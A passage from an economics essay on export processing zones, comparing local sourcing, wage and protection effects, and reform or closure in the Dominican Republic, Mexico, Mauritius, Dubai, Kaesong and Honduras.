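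Zones in 92 industrial parks produced 66.5 per cent of Dominican exports in 2024, according to Diario Digital's *Destacan sector fue responsable del 66.5% de las exportaciones en el 2024* (2025). In December 2025 the news site DR1 (2025) reported record employment in the zones and 861 companies, including call centres. Zone exports in the first three months of 2026 were $2,085 million, up 4.3 per cent from a year earlier, according to DMK Lawyers' *Free trade zones consolidate their growth and strengthen exports in 2026* (2026).

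### Mexico: the same rules, two kinds of factory

Mexico started its programme along the American border in 1965. Its single-factory zones, the maquiladoras, made mainly clothing, electronics and car parts. For decades they bought no more than 3 per cent of their materials from Mexican sources.

In 1972 the government offered the same terms to factories in the rest of the country. By the 1990s nearly 500, about a quarter of the total, were in the interior, many of them near the cities where Mexico's protected industries had grown up. Maquiladoras in Mexico City bought 31 per cent of their materials in Mexico, those in Guadalajara 16 per cent and those in Monterrey 10.5 per cent. The gap appears in every industry for which Schrank gives figures. Schrank's figures, from about 1993, cover services as well as materials, so they are higher than the 3 per cent above.

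| Industry | Mexican share of inputs, border plants (per cent) | Interior plants (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 33.3 | 86.6 |
| Furniture | 10.6 | 54.7 |
| Clothing | 6.1 | 15.0 |
| Electrical machinery | 5.0 | 17.2 |
| Vehicles and parts | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Electronic components | 4.9 | 11.8 |

Interior and border plants had the same legal privileges, so those cannot explain the difference. Patricia Wilson, who wrote the standard study of the newer plants, traced it to the factories' origins. Many interior maquiladoras were Mexican firms that had turned to exporting and kept some of their existing suppliers, while most border plants were foreign from the start and relied on imports. She did not think transport costs were the reason. Distance could still have mattered, since a plant in Tijuana can get parts by truck from California the same day, but distance alone seems unlikely to explain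 a gap as wide as the one in furniture.

The North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994 removed much of what made maquiladoras special. They had paid no duty on imported parts as long as they exported the product. After a transition period, the agreement limited this relief on goods sent to the United States or Canada to the Mexican duty on the parts or the US or Canadian duty on the finished product, whichever was smaller.

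For example, suppose a Mexican factory puts a $100 Japanese component, subject to 15 per cent Mexican duty, into a television that enters the United States duty-free. Relief is limited to the lesser of the two duties, $15 and zero, so the factory pays the full $15. It would pay no duty on a component bought in Mexico, or on an American component that qualified under the agreement. The rule therefore favoured North American suppliers in general. A Mexican parts maker gained an advantage over a Japanese one but still had to beat competitors in Texas.

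According to Farole and Akinci's volume, Mexico replaced incentives tied to exports with ones tied to investment or jobs. Schrank cites an OECD judgement that border factories could now become more integrated into the Mexican economy, but his purchasing figures are from before the agreement, so they don't show whether border plants bought more from Mexican firms afterwards.

### Schrank's life cycle

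Economists at the OECD proposed in 1984 that export zones go through a life cycle. Foreign firms arrive first and show that exporting from the country is possible. Local manufacturers begin to supply them, and some start exporting themselves. These local firms would benefit from lower tariffs throughout the country, so they press for reform. Eventually the zone offers no special advantage and merges into the surrounding economy.

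Schrank accepts this account for large countries. He thinks the outcome depends on the local firms outside the zone, whose abilities depend on how well they developed behind tariffs. A large home market lets several factories reach an efficient size and compete with one another. In a small market one or two factories are enough, and they stay inefficient. They can't supply the zone or export, so they would only lose from freer trade. They want to keep the tariffs, and they can point to the zone's jobs and dollars as proof that the country can sustain them.

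Better government could also explain the difference between South Korea and the Dominican Republic. Schrank tested this with Mexico, a large country without Korea's record of effective industrial planning. Plants in Mexico's interior bought from local suppliers, which supports his argument. But Mexico City's protected industries were also old and diverse, so the example shows the value of existing industry more clearly than the value of a large population.

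He then compared 12 countries by the share of zone exports left after subtracting imported inputs. The share ranged from 12 per cent in Jamaica to 53 per cent in Indonesia and tended to be higher in more populous countries, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Bangladesh was the main exception, at only 20 per cent despite having over 100 million people. The share includes wages, and the figures come from years between the 1980s and 1998, so it is a rough guide to purchases from local suppliers.

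For 20 countries around 1990, he used regression to explain the ratio of zone jobs to other industrial jobs:

ln(zone jobs / other industrial jobs) = a + b₁ × age + b₂ × age² + c × ln(population)

Age is the number of years since the country's first zone opened. The life-cycle theory predicts that the ratio rises and later falls, so b₁ should be positive and b₂ negative. Both had the expected sign, but neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Population had a clear effect, with c estimated at −0.60, so a country with twice the population had a ratio about a third lower. When he added an index of government effectiveness, the effect of population grew and the index had no clear effect.

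The regression supports Schrank's argument less than it appears to, because the ratio doesn't measure local purchasing. A zone with 50,000 workers would be a much smaller part of industry in India than in Jamaica, even if it bought nothing locally in either country. Zones may not grow in proportion to population, in which case large countries would have low ratios whatever their suppliers did. The regression is consistent with Schrank's argument, but it would also be consistent with suppliers having no effect.

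Small countries that did develop suppliers challenge his argument more directly. Saint Lucia is one, and in Mauritius local producers were supplying 41 per cent of the inputs for the zone's clothing factories by 1982. Willmore's explanation, that the outcome depends on how governments treat suppliers, fits these two countries better than market size does. Still, Saint Lucia's suppliers mostly made boxes and plastic bags, and they could do so because the banana trade already needed both. Good rules seem to let existing local firms supply the zone, but they do not create firms that can make precision parts.

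### Do zones let governments put off reform?

In a 1992 study, the World Bank worried that governments would use the exports and jobs from their zones to "muddle along without reforms". It advised them to open the whole economy to trade first. Other economists, including Dani Rodrik, saw zones as a gentler way to do this, much like China's two-track prices, because the new exporters could grow without bankrupting the old factories.

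The Dominican Republic's experience lends some support to the Bank's worry. Carlos Despradel, a former governor of its central bank, said the country had failed to turn its whole economy towards exports because of the relief that zones, tourism and remittances provided. Ferrantino and colleagues think the zone industry's political strength kept attention on low wages, tax breaks and trade preferences, and may have distracted governments from unreliable electricity and high transport costs.

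Nobody can know what the Dominican government would have done without its zones. In the 2000s, while the zones were losing tens of thousands of jobs, it cut tariffs and abolished import surcharges and export taxes, and in 2007 it joined a free trade agreement with the United States and Central America. Reform was therefore possible with the zones in place, but it came more than thirty years after the first one opened, when the easy growth in clothing was over. This timing is consistent with the Bank's argument.

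## Mauritius and Dubai: privileges extended from the zones to the whole economy

From 1970, a factory anywhere on Mauritius, an Indian Ocean island of about 1.25 million people, could hold export processing zone status. By 2000 the zone produced about 12 per cent of national output, more than the Dominican Republic's zones did at their peak. The government also used some of the highest import barriers in Africa to protect factories that made goods for local shoppers. It began narrowing the difference between the two groups of factories in 1984 and ended the zone as a separate legal category in 2006. Dubai has gone less far. Its zones still have their own rules, but since 2025 their firms have been able to buy permission to work in the rest of the emirate.

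### A zone made of certificates

When Mauritius became independent from Britain in 1968, sugar brought in 90 per cent of its export earnings and 17 per cent of the labour force was unemployed, according to Willmore. Since 1964 a government scheme had encouraged factories that made substitutes for imports, but a market of under a million people had room for only a few of them.

Several people and institutions helped create the Mauritian zone. Neveling's *Genealogies of a miracle* gives part of the credit to James Meade, the British economist who surveyed the island in 1960. Meade's report led to a development bank and tax breaks for new industries. Edouard Lim Fat, a Mauritian economist, then studied zones in Taiwan and Puerto Rico and argued for one in Mauritius in a magazine published by the sugar industry, whose owners he needed to win over. A World Bank mission doubted that a zone would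 work, but after UNIDO recommended one, the Bank changed its mind and lent money for industrial estates.

Mauritius's parliament passed the Export Processing Zone Act in December 1970. It offered the usual tax holidays, duty-free inputs and freedom to send profits abroad. A firm needed a certificate to qualify but did not have to move to a designated area. By UNCTAD's definition these factories were "free points", like the maquiladoras of Mexico, and in effect each had its own customs boundary with the domestic economy. Customs officers had to check that duty-free cloth was exported as shirts, and the government limited how much a zone firm could sell locally. Enforcing such rules takes a competent administration. Subramanian (2001), in *Mauritius*, reports that zones elsewhere in Africa offered investors the same incentives but suffered from abuses and leakage.

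Firms in the zone could be at any address, so local businessmen could join easily, and many had sugar profits to invest. According to Frankel's *Mauritius* (2010), the governing Labour Party had given up the idea of nationalising the plantations by 1960, so the mostly Franco-Mauritian owners still had their estates when sugar prices soared in the early 1970s. Neveling describes how they put the profits into joint ventures with textile firms from Europe and Hong Kong.

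European consumers indirectly supplied some of this capital. The European Union guaranteed to buy a fixed amount of Mauritian sugar at a price that averaged about 90 per cent above the world price between 1977 and 2000. The arrangement was worth 5.4 per cent of national output a year.

Hong Kong firms came to Mauritius for its cheap labour, small Chinese community and unused clothing quotas. In 1984 wholly foreign-owned firms employed 12 per cent of the zone's workers, against 72 per cent in South Korea's zones, according to Subramanian's *The Mauritian Success Story and its Lessons* (2009). By 1990 Mauritians owned 53 per cent of the equity in zone firms.

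### Two shirt factories in one street

Suppose two shirt factories stand side by side in Port Louis, the capital, in 1980. The first has a zone certificate and exports its shirts. It can import cloth duty-free and dismiss workers without notice or severance pay. The second makes shirts for Mauritians. It must follow the ordinary labour laws, but it has some protection from foreign shirts, which face a tariff and may need an import licence. Licensing covered nearly 60 per cent of imports at the time.

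The second factory belongs to the shielded sector, and a tariff is worth more to it than the rate suggests. If a foreign shirt costs $10 and the tariff is 50 per cent, the factory can charge $15. If its cloth costs $6 and pays no duty, the factory has $9 left for wages and profit, instead of the $4 it would have at world prices. The 50 per cent tariff has raised the value it adds by 125 per cent. Economists call this the effective rate of protection:

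effective protection = (value added at protected prices − value added at world prices) / value added at world prices

Subramanian puts average protection for the sector at about 127 per cent in the 1980s, so protected factories had little reason to export or to welcome competition.

The zone's workers were also mostly women, who held 79 per cent of jobs there in 1984 and 31 per cent of jobs elsewhere. The law encouraged this by setting a lower minimum wage for women than for men. Willmore and Subramanian agree that women were cheaper to hire, but Willmore writes that zone minimum wages were also well below those in the rest of the economy, while Subramanian says that the legal minimum was the same and only the rate for women was lower.

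Paying women less protected men's wages as well as exporters' profits. If the zone had recruited men from the protected factories, those factories would have had to raise pay to keep them. Instead, it could expand by hiring women, many of whom had not had paid jobs before. The economist Dani Rodrik concluded that the scheme had no identifiable losers, an argument economists also made about China's two-track prices. But the women lost out through lower wages and weaker rights. During the 1970s they went on strike over working conditions and the lack of social security, and confronted riot police.

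### How the wage gap closed

The zone had 17,000 workers in 1976 and stagnated at the end of the decade. It grew quickly from 1983, reaching 90,000 jobs by 1990. Unemployment fell from 22 per cent in 1982 to 4 per cent in 1989, and sugar planters reportedly struggled to find workers for the harvest.

Wages changed much as the Lewis model predicts. The zone's wages were about 32 per cent below those in other manufacturing in the 1980s, when many people were looking for work, and 7 per cent below in the 1990s, when few people were left to hire. Willmore wrote in 1996 that lenient labour rules no longer gave zone firms much advantage, because they had to pay well above the legal minimum wage to attract workers.

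In late 1984 the Mauritian government abolished the zone's minimum wage for men, who had been too expensive for most factories, but kept the one for women. Men's share of zone jobs rose from about 20 per cent to 34 per cent in 1988.

Employers found another source of cheap labour in the 1990s, when the government let them bring in contract workers from South Asia and later from China. Subramanian cites an estimate that by the late 2000s foreigners made up over 30 per cent of the workforce in textiles and clothing. Neveling reports that many worked in very harsh conditions. The wage gap between the zone and the rest of the island had narrowed, but employers in the zone increasingly relied on foreign workers, who had weaker bargaining power.

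### How large the zone was

Some widely quoted figures for the zone are too high. Subramanian wrote in 2001 that it produced 26 per cent of national output and 66 per cent of exports and employed 36 per cent of workers. The official statistics in Ancharaz and Tandrayen-Ragoobur (2010), in *Impact of China-Africa Trade Relations*, show all manufacturing at 23.5 per cent of output in 2000 and the zone at 12 per cent. Since the zone consisted mostly of factories, it can hardly have produced more than all manufacturing, so 12 per cent is the better figure.

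The employment share has a similar problem. Willmore equates the 90,000 zone workers of 1990 with nearly a third of all jobs. That would mean fewer than 300,000 people had jobs in a population of 1.06 million with almost no unemployment. Willmore's job total probably counts only larger employers. If four in ten Mauritians worked, the zone employed about a fifth of them, still a very large share for factories that exported most of their output.

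### How much of the growth came from the zone

Mauritius grew by more than 5 per cent a year for about three decades, and economists have disagreed about why. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner counted it among the countries with liberal trade policies. Subramanian and Roy (2001), in *Who Can Explain The Mauritian Miracle*, thought that arguments based on openness were misleading or incomplete. An index devised at the IMF supports their view, as it still gave the island ten out of ten for trade restrictiveness in the early 1990s.

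The economist Paul Romer argued that the zone worked because foreign firms brought ideas that local people could copy. The high share of local ownership could be evidence against this view, or it could show how quickly Mauritians learned. Willmore says Hong Kong investors set up the first garment factories and local businessmen followed their example. But foreign investors did not bring a similar boom to Zimbabwe, Senegal, Madagascar or Cameroon, which also had zones.

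Rodrik argued that Mauritius kept its import barriers but made exporting profitable through the zone. This is normally difficult because tariffs draw workers and money into protected industries and away from exports, so a tax on imports is in effect also a tax on exports. Mauritius tried to offset this effect with tax breaks, duty-free inputs and cheaper labour. Subramanian measured how far it succeeded, and also considered the help that exporters got from American and European trade preferences.

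| Average, per cent | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Effective protection for firms selling at home | 127 | 65 |
| Help for exporters from lower zone wages | 32–39 | 7–20 |
| Help for exporters from preferences abroad | 52 | 47 |
| Total help for exporters | 84–91 | 54–66 |

The range for wages depends on whether he compares the zone with other manufacturing or with the whole economy. He concludes that the policies together were close to neutral between exporting and selling at home. Foreign preferences contributed more to this neutrality than the government's own measures did.

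His numbers fit the 1990s better than the 1980s, when the zone grew fastest. Help for exporters then offset only 66 to 72 per cent of the protection, and most of the preference was for sugar, which the zone did not produce. Preferences on clothing were worth only 15 per cent, so a shirt factory got 47 to 54 per cent in total, well under half of what protected firms received. Even that may be an overestimate, because he counts the whole wage gap as a subsidy, when part of it probably reflects zone workers' lack of experience.

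The sugar preference did little to encourage more sugar exports. It applied to a fixed volume, so, like the planned quota in China's two-track system, it made the owners richer without making it more profitable to export an extra tonne. It affected the zone mainly by giving those owners money to invest.

Protected firms still had the better deal, but the zone probably boomed because those firms had no room to grow in the small home market they already supplied. About one worker in five was unemployed in 1983, so zone factories did not have to outbid protected firms for labour.

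The zone law does not explain the timing either, since it was more than twelve years old when the boom began. By then Mauritius had devalued its currency in 1979 and 1981, the American and British economies were recovering, and Hong Kong firms were running out of quota at home. These changes made the island a better place to sew clothes for export.

Subramanian thinks the deeper cause of the growth was good institutions, including a government that could run a zone honestly, though his statistical analysis leaves much of the growth unexplained. Frankel reviews six explanations and rejects each at least in part. He lists a well-managed zone, spending on education and a competitive exchange rate among the country's good policies. He traces these policies to choices made around independence, such as having no army, respecting the sugar owners' property and sharing power among ethnic groups.

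Neveling objects to the idea of a Mauritian miracle. He argues that the country benefited from quotas dating back to colonial rule and from workers who had won rights through strikes since the 1930s. This usefully corrects accounts that credit only good policy, but workers also fought for their rights in countries that did not grow.

The evidence suggests that the zone was necessary but far from sufficient. Tariffs averaged close to 100 per cent, and a clothing exporter who paid duty on cloth could not have competed abroad, so the island needed some way to exempt exporters. Its gains from the exemption also depended on honest customs officers, money from sugar and European limits on clothing imports from Hong Kong.

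### Merging the two regimes

The merger took more than twenty years. In 1984, during an adjustment programme backed by the World Bank, the government began giving incentives to exporters without certificates and easing the limits on what zone firms could sell at home. By 1996 Willmore found almost no difference between the incentives for exporters inside and outside the scheme.

Firms that sold to Mauritians kept their protection much longer. The average tariff on manufactures fell from 86 per cent in 1980 to 30 per cent in 1994, according to the World Bank. The WTO's *Trade Policy Review* (2001) found that the economy was still partly dual, with fairly high protection for firms selling at home and special incentives for exporters.

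Then the preferences that had supported the exporters ended. The clothing quotas expired on 1 January 2005, and the European Union decided to cut its guaranteed sugar price by 36 per cent over four years. Oil prices were also rising. According to Frankel, clothing and textile output fell by 30 per cent and employment in the industry by 25 per cent. The IMF (2007) called the damage to the island's terms of trade permanent.

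Rama Sithanen, finance minister in the government elected in 2005, presented his response in June 2006. He wanted the economy to compete globally instead of depending on preferences, according to FSC Mauritius' *Mauritius Budget 2006-2007* (2006). INSEE's *Un programme de réforme d'envergure*, written by a finance ministry economist, describes the main changes. The government would phase out the distinction between zone firms and others, end import duties on materials for all industrial firms and cut company tax from 25 to 15 per cent. The Finance Act 2006 repealed the export scheme, which Mauritius had reported to the World Trade Organization as containing export subsidies.

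Local manufacturers thus gained one of the zone's main privileges, duty-free inputs. But exporters had to start paying value added tax (VAT) on imports like everyone else in October 2006, according to the Mauritius Revenue Authority's *VAT on Supplies Made to Export Enterprises* (2006). The authority promised to fast-track refunds.

The most visible push for the merger therefore came from the finance ministry, under pressure from changes abroad. Under the OECD economists' life cycle, it would have come from local suppliers. Reform was also easier than it would have been in 1980, because the wage gap had nearly closed and tariffs had been falling for two decades.

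### Who lost protection and how the government compensated them

Small firms that sold to Mauritians lost the most from lower tariffs. Suppose a soap maker sells at the world price of $10 plus a 30 per cent tariff, and uses $5 of imported chemicals on which it pays 10 per cent duty. It has $7.50 left for wages and profit. If the tariff on soap falls to 15 per cent, it has $6 left. If the duty on chemicals is also removed, it has $6.50 left, which offsets a third of its loss.

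Actual tariffs fell further than this, from an average of 19.9 per cent in 2001 to 6.6 per cent in 2007, by which time about 80 per cent of product categories were duty-free. Imports from China rose from $158 million in 2000 to $444 million in 2007. Ancharaz and Tandrayen-Ragoobur find that consumers gained most from these imports and small local producers suffered most. Cheap Chinese goods would have hurt these producers at the old tariffs too, so the merger accounts for only part of their losses.

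The government's main compensation was a five-year "Empowerment Programme" worth 5 billion rupees ($150 million). It paid for training, freed land for small businesses and social housing, and offered small firms finance and technical help. A separate fund was to put 250 million rupees into company restructuring. The programme's $30 million a year was well under half a per cent of national output, whereas Subramanian estimates that sugar and clothing preferences had been worth about 4.5 per cent a year in the 1990s.

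Laid-off zone workers had also lost the protection of clothing quotas abroad. The government offered them vocational training and small loans. Neveling interviewed many of the women in 2003 and 2004, before the merger, and those aged 40 and over told him they had no realistic chance of starting again in tourism or as shop owners.

The factories recovered better than their former workers. Exports in the mostly clothing category fell from $1,074 million in 2004 to $878 million in 2005, then rose to $1,025 million in 2007. Subramanian notes that zone exports picked up in 2006 while employment kept falling, and thinks firms were investing in spinning and weaving. Frankel visited a company that had added a highly automated textile plant beside its clothing factory, where a few young workers on roller skates tended the textile machines.

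### What Mauritius still protects

Mauritius kept part of its protected sector. In 2007 it still had high tariffs on certain textiles and footwear, and the IMF (2008) was still urging the government to withdraw state companies from importing and distributing basic goods. The government also kept a freeport with its own incentives.

Exporters have since regained a tax privilege. Chambers' *Corporate Tax 2026* lists a general company tax rate of 15 per cent and a rate of 3 per cent for firms that export goods. However, exporters no longer need a zone certificate, and the duty-free inputs of 2006 were available to every manufacturer.

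### Dubai: the right to be a partner

In Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates, a legal right largely set the shielded sector apart. In zones such as Jebel Ali, which surrounds the emirate's main port, a foreigner could own all of a company. On the mainland, as the rest of the emirate is usually called, a foreign investor generally needed an Emirati partner with a majority of the shares.

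Suppose a foreign couple wants to open a furniture shop in Dubai. They supply all the money and do all the work, but an Emirati must hold most of the shares on paper. A side agreement gives the couple the profits and pays their partner a fixed fee of, say, 50,000 dirhams a year. The partner earns this for being a citizen, and a partner in twenty such shops earns a million dirhams a year. Some partners contributed capital and contacts, but the rule also created income for people who contributed neither. It spread some of the gains from foreign business among citizens without a tax, though those with the best connections could collect the most.

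The zones did not threaten this income, since their companies could not normally do business on the mainland. Baker McKenzie's *Unlocking new opportunities for free zone companies* notes that a few zones had agreements with the city's economy department that allowed exceptions. A foreign investor who wanted both full ownership and local customers often had to run two companies.

The federal government later dropped the rule requiring majority local ownership for most kinds of mainland business but kept restrictions in some strategic ones. Partners whose only contribution was their citizenship lost most of their bargaining power, but unlike Mauritius's soap makers, they had no factories to close or workers to retrain. Foreigners might still pay for their help with officials or customers.

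Dubai also opened the courts of one zone, its financial centre, to outside companies. These courts work in English and follow common law, while the mainland courts work in Arabic. Companies with no connection to the centre can now agree in writing to take their disputes there. Parties who prefer the mainland courts can still use them, so Dubai extended the zone's rules without abolishing the old ones.

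### A pass to the mainland

In March 2025 Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, issued a resolution that lets zone firms work on the mainland, according to BSA Law's *Free Zone Companies Cleared to Operate on Mainland*. A firm can get a one-year licence for a branch, a one-year licence to operate from its zone, or a temporary permit of up to six months for particular activities (KPMG, *UAE*, 2025). The temporary permit costs 5,000 dirhams, about $1,360, according to VATupdate's *The Free Zone Mainland Operating Permit* (2025).

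For example, a design studio in a zone might win a four-month contract with a mainland hotel. Before the change, it would usually have needed a second company or a mainland firm as a go-between. Now it can apply online for a permit, keep separate accounts for the contract and pay the 9 per cent company tax on the contract's earnings. The separate accounts stop the studio from counting mainland income as zone income, much as customs officers kept a Mauritian factory separate from the rest of the economy.

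The government drove the change. CMS's *Dubai's Game-Changer* links the resolution to a government plan to double the size of Dubai's economy by 2033. The likely losers are the intermediaries that zone firms no longer need and mainland firms in the same trades, which now compete with zone firms that pay lower taxes on the rest of their business. The government limited the number of losers at first by opening only unregulated fields such as technology, consultancy and design.

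Regulated trades therefore stayed closed to permit holders at the start. Chambers' *Expanding Beyond the Free Zone* notes that the resolution does not apply to financial institutions licensed in the financial centre. VATupdate reports a forecast that business between the zones and the mainland will rise by 15 to 20 per cent in the first year. Each zone firm must still get a licence or permit before it sells to the mainland, and the government can decide which trades qualify and what firms pay.

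## Kaesong and Próspera: zones that governments closed or disowned

Kaesong and Próspera ended up cut off, whereas governments in Mauritius and Dubai brought their zones closer to the rest of the economy when it suited them. South Korea pulled its companies out of Kaesong, a factory park just inside North Korea, in February 2016. In Honduras, Supreme Court rulings have left Próspera, a privately run zone on a Caribbean island, without a legal basis. The zone was still operating in mid-2026, however, and its investors were claiming $10.7 billion from the state.

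### A South Korean factory park in North Korea

Hyundai, a South Korean conglomerate, proposed the Kaesong project in 1998, when Seoul was trying to improve relations with the North. *The Kaesong North-South Korean Industrial Complex*, a 2011 report by the US Congressional Research Service, describes the terms. A Hyundai subsidiary paid North Korea $12 million for a 50-year lease. Seoul agreed to provide $223 million of the $374 million needed for the first stage, and it insured up to 90 per cent of each company's investment, with a limit of about $5.4 million. Goods moved in and out duty-free, and companies paid no tax until five years after their first profit.

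Kaesong's first factories opened in December 2004. The full plan was for 2,000 companies and 500,000 workers, but the zone never got past its first stage. *The Shutdown of the Joint North/South Korean Kaesong Industrial Complex* (Manyin 2016) gives figures from South Korea's Ministry of Unification.

| Year | South Korean firms | North Korean workers | Output ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 11 | 6,000 | 15 |
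| 2008 | 93 | 39,000 | 250 |
| 2010 | 121 | 47,000 | 323 |
| 2012 | 123 | 53,400 | 470 |
| 2013 | 123 | 52,329 | 224 |
| 2015 (to October) | 124 | 54,357 | 470 |

Most of the factories at Kaesong made clothes and textiles. Their output was less than 0.04 per cent of South Korea's economy, according to Frank and Clément's *Closing the Kaesŏng Industrial Zone* (2016).

The zone mattered much more to North Korea, though estimates differ widely. Frank and Clément put the country's income from the zone at 3.8 per cent of its known legal exports, while Manyin thinks the zone may have accounted for 20 to 30 per cent. The higher estimate probably includes the full value of the goods that left the zone, including the South Korean cloth and parts in them. The lower one includes only the $120 million or so a year that North Korea was paid.

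### Which channels were open

CRS found no purchases by the Kaesong zone from North Korea other than labour, land and materials for building the site, and the factories sold nothing in North Korean markets. The zone's electricity came from South Korea. The developers had bought North Korean sand and gravel, but those purchases had mostly stopped by 2010. The zone did supply the city of Kaesong with water, which took about a quarter of its treatment plant's capacity.

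Workers at Kaesong received only part of their wages. If a seamstress earned $100 in a month, her employer paid a North Korean state agency $115 in dollars, including $15 for social insurance. The agency also kept $30 of her pay as a "socio-cultural" fee. She received the remaining $70, mostly in coupons for state-run shops. The zone's labour law required employers to pay workers directly in cash, but North Korea said this was impossible because the zone had no currency exchange.

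The value of the $70 is disputed. Some critics converted it to won at the official exchange rate and back to dollars at the black-market rate, and concluded that workers earned about $5 a month. *The Real Economics of Kaesong* (2016), an article on 38 North, a website about North Korea, argues that the coupons bought food below market prices. The businessman who ran the shops from 2004 to 2006 spent $233,400 on stock in one month when workers' pay after deductions was $264,000, so nearly 90 per cent of their pay came back to them as goods.

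That evidence ends in 2007, when the North Korean government took over the shops. A trader who left Kaesong in the mid-2010s told the South Korean researcher Lee Si-hyo that early workers took home 100 kilograms of rice at a time, and later ones only 20 kilograms with some oil and sugar. Lee's 2024 study of Kaesong city also reports that official pay rose from $68 a month in 2006 to $137 in 2013. If the trader is right, the state was keeping a growing share. Even so, she said the zone ended the fear of starvation that had hung over the city since the late 1990s.

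Competition between employers could not push wages up much. Kaesong's minimum wage could rise by no more than 5 per cent a year, and it rose from $50 a month in 2004 to $73.87 in 2015, an average of 3.6 per cent a year. According to CRS, workers had no right to change employers. 38 North presumes that they could leave a bad employer because labour was scarce, but it offers no evidence that anyone did.

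Labour was scarce in Kaesong. About 28 per cent of the city's people worked in the zone, and there was no long-distance transport to bring in more. In 2007 South Korea's president promised to build dormitories for tens of thousands of workers from farther away, but his successor cancelled them. The zone could hire few people who lived beyond the reach of its 200 or so commuter buses, unlike Shenzhen, which had grown by drawing in millions of migrants.

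Skills spread even less than wages. The state agency recruited the workers, and South Korean managers generally had to give orders through North Korean managers, who passed them to team leaders. Lim (2013), in *Capacity Building at the Kaesong Industrial Complex*, reports that southern companies could therefore give workers little more than technical guidance, though the rule loosened over the years. Workers still learned, and one shoe company brought some production lines to 60 per cent of South Korean productivity in eight months. But a good line supervisor could not leave to start her own firm, as Mauritians had done. Lim notes that China's zones spread know-how because China was also letting people found companies outside them.

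Hard currency was the one thing North Korea's leaders let flow freely from the zone. By the South Korean government's count, the zone brought them more than $500 million in total. Frank and Clément treat all the wages as income for the state, because it could pay workers in money it printed. That overstates the state's income in the early years, when the shopkeeper exchanged the coupons for dollars and used the dollars to buy goods in China and Malaysia.

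Kaesong's rules did not spread to the rest of North Korea either. Many South Koreans had hoped that the zone would lead to market reform in the North, and North Korean officials were keen to learn about tax, insurance and finance. The Korea Times (2012) reported a South Korean official's view that the North was still far from making a sincere effort at reform. Wrobel, writing after the zone reopened in 2013, concluded that it had failed to teach North Koreans about markets and had become mainly a way for the North to earn money. The rules were also a poor model for workers' rights. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea* (2006) criticised their gaps on freedom of association, collective bargaining, sex discrimination and child labour.

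### What changed in the city of Kaesong

Few outsiders could visit Kaesong, so Lee Si-hyo used satellite data on night-time light to study its economy. Between 2002 and 2013, light in urban Kaesong grew 2.5 times, compared with 1.7 times in North Korean cities overall. From 2014 to 2017, as sanctions tightened and the zone closed, it fell by 4 per cent while other cities' light grew 1.4 times. This suggests that the zone made the city richer.

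The light figures are rough, however, and the direction of the change is more believable than its size. The study uses one satellite system up to 2013 and a sharper one afterwards. Kaesong is much darker than the average North Korean city in the older data and much brighter in the newer data. Some of the light recorded near the zone before 2014 may also have been glare from the factories.

Despite the extra income, the built-up share of urban Kaesong rose by only 6 per cent between 2000 and 2020, against 33 per cent in North Korean cities overall. Lee Si-hyo argues that this is because the ruling party decides what North Korea builds and could therefore spend the zone's revenue in places it cared about more. According to the trader, the authorities housed newly arrived workers in disused factories, empty houses and storerooms.

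Goods left the zone, mostly without permission. Workers sold the chocolate snacks that employers handed out, and some stole cloth and supplies. Buyers with cash met them as they got off the buses, and wholesalers resold the goods across the country. The trader said the biggest dealers were people with political connections, such as party officials' wives, whose houses were large enough to use as warehouses. The zone had almost no legal links to the local economy, but it strengthened an illegal market, and much of the profit went to families close to the party.

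Lee Si-hyo interviewed five people who had left North Korea, and only one, the trader, had lived in Kaesong while the factories were running. A larger sample would have been hard to find, because only 79 people from Kaesong had reached the South by September 2023.

Most testimony about what the North Korean workers thought comes from South Koreans who worked at Kaesong. The official quoted in The Korea Times said that workers who had once complained of exploitation now volunteered for longer hours and admired southern products. But the overtime was paid, so volunteering for it is weak evidence that their views had changed. According to 38 North, some workers could earn up to $240 a month with overtime and bonuses.

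Frank and Clément think exposing North Korean workers to conditions at Kaesong was politically risky for Pyongyang. The state chose and briefed the workers carefully, but they spent their days in clean, well-lit factories with hot water, alongside South Korean managers. Frank and Clément compare this to East Germany, whose deals with the West earned hard currency but helped to discredit the government at home. The comparison is plausible, but nobody has been able to survey the workers, and any discontent they felt had no visible effect.

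### The closure of February 2016

Kaesong had survived several crises. In 2009 North Korea shut the border for several days, trapping hundreds of South Koreans in the zone. In 2010 a North Korean torpedo sank a South Korean warship, and later that year North Korean artillery shelled a South Korean island. After the sinking, Seoul cut off other trade with the North but kept Kaesong open. According to CRS, both sides would have lost money if the zone closed, and neither wanted to be blamed.

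In April 2013 North Korea withdrew its workers from Kaesong, ostensibly in protest at US–South Korean military exercises. The zone stayed shut for about five months, and it produced less than half as much that year as in 2012.

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 6 January 2016 and launched a satellite on 7 February. Three days later, South Korean President Park Geun-hye's government announced a complete shutdown of Kaesong, saying that Pyongyang had used the zone's revenue for weapons. North Korea then expelled the remaining South Koreans, froze their companies' assets, cut two military hotlines and put the site under army control.

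38 North doubts that much of the money reached the weapons programme. It estimates that $47 million of the $120 million paid in 2015 remained after workers' pay. Running a city the size of Kaesong would have taken about $39 million, assuming it spent a tenth as much per person as a South Korean city of similar size, though the tenth is a guess. Even if every dollar went to schools and hospitals in Kaesong, this could have freed up state money to spend elsewhere. The Park government's claim is therefore hard to prove, but the 38 North estimate does not refute it.

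The closure did little damage to the South Korean economy, though it hurt the companies and left 679 secondary schools needing a new uniform supplier. The South Korean government had insured the investors, and its payouts would have totaled about $670 million if all 124 firms had claimed the maximum.

Kaesong has not reopened. By 2018 North Korea had dropped it from its guide for foreign investors, and in 2020 it destroyed the two governments' shared liaison office there. Jeongmin Kim (2026) reports in *Seoul laments ‘self-inflicted’ closure of joint industrial park with North Korea* that South Korea's Unification Ministry expressed "deep regret" over a "self-inflicted" suspension on the tenth anniversary of the closure. Jooheon Kim (2026) reports in *Seoul triples budget for inter-Korean projects, slashes funds for human rights* that South Korea's parliament more than tripled the budget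 for loans to inter-Korean infrastructure projects, to $151.5 million, in December 2026. But South Korea cannot restart the zone without North Korea's agreement.

### A zone with its own courts in Honduras

Honduras's garment zones offered firms tax and customs privileges, but the state still governed them. A later law created "zones for employment and economic development", known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. In these zones, foreign companies can administer territory with their own rules, courts and tax systems, according to *Honduras* (2026), an article on the Spanish activist news site Tercera Información.

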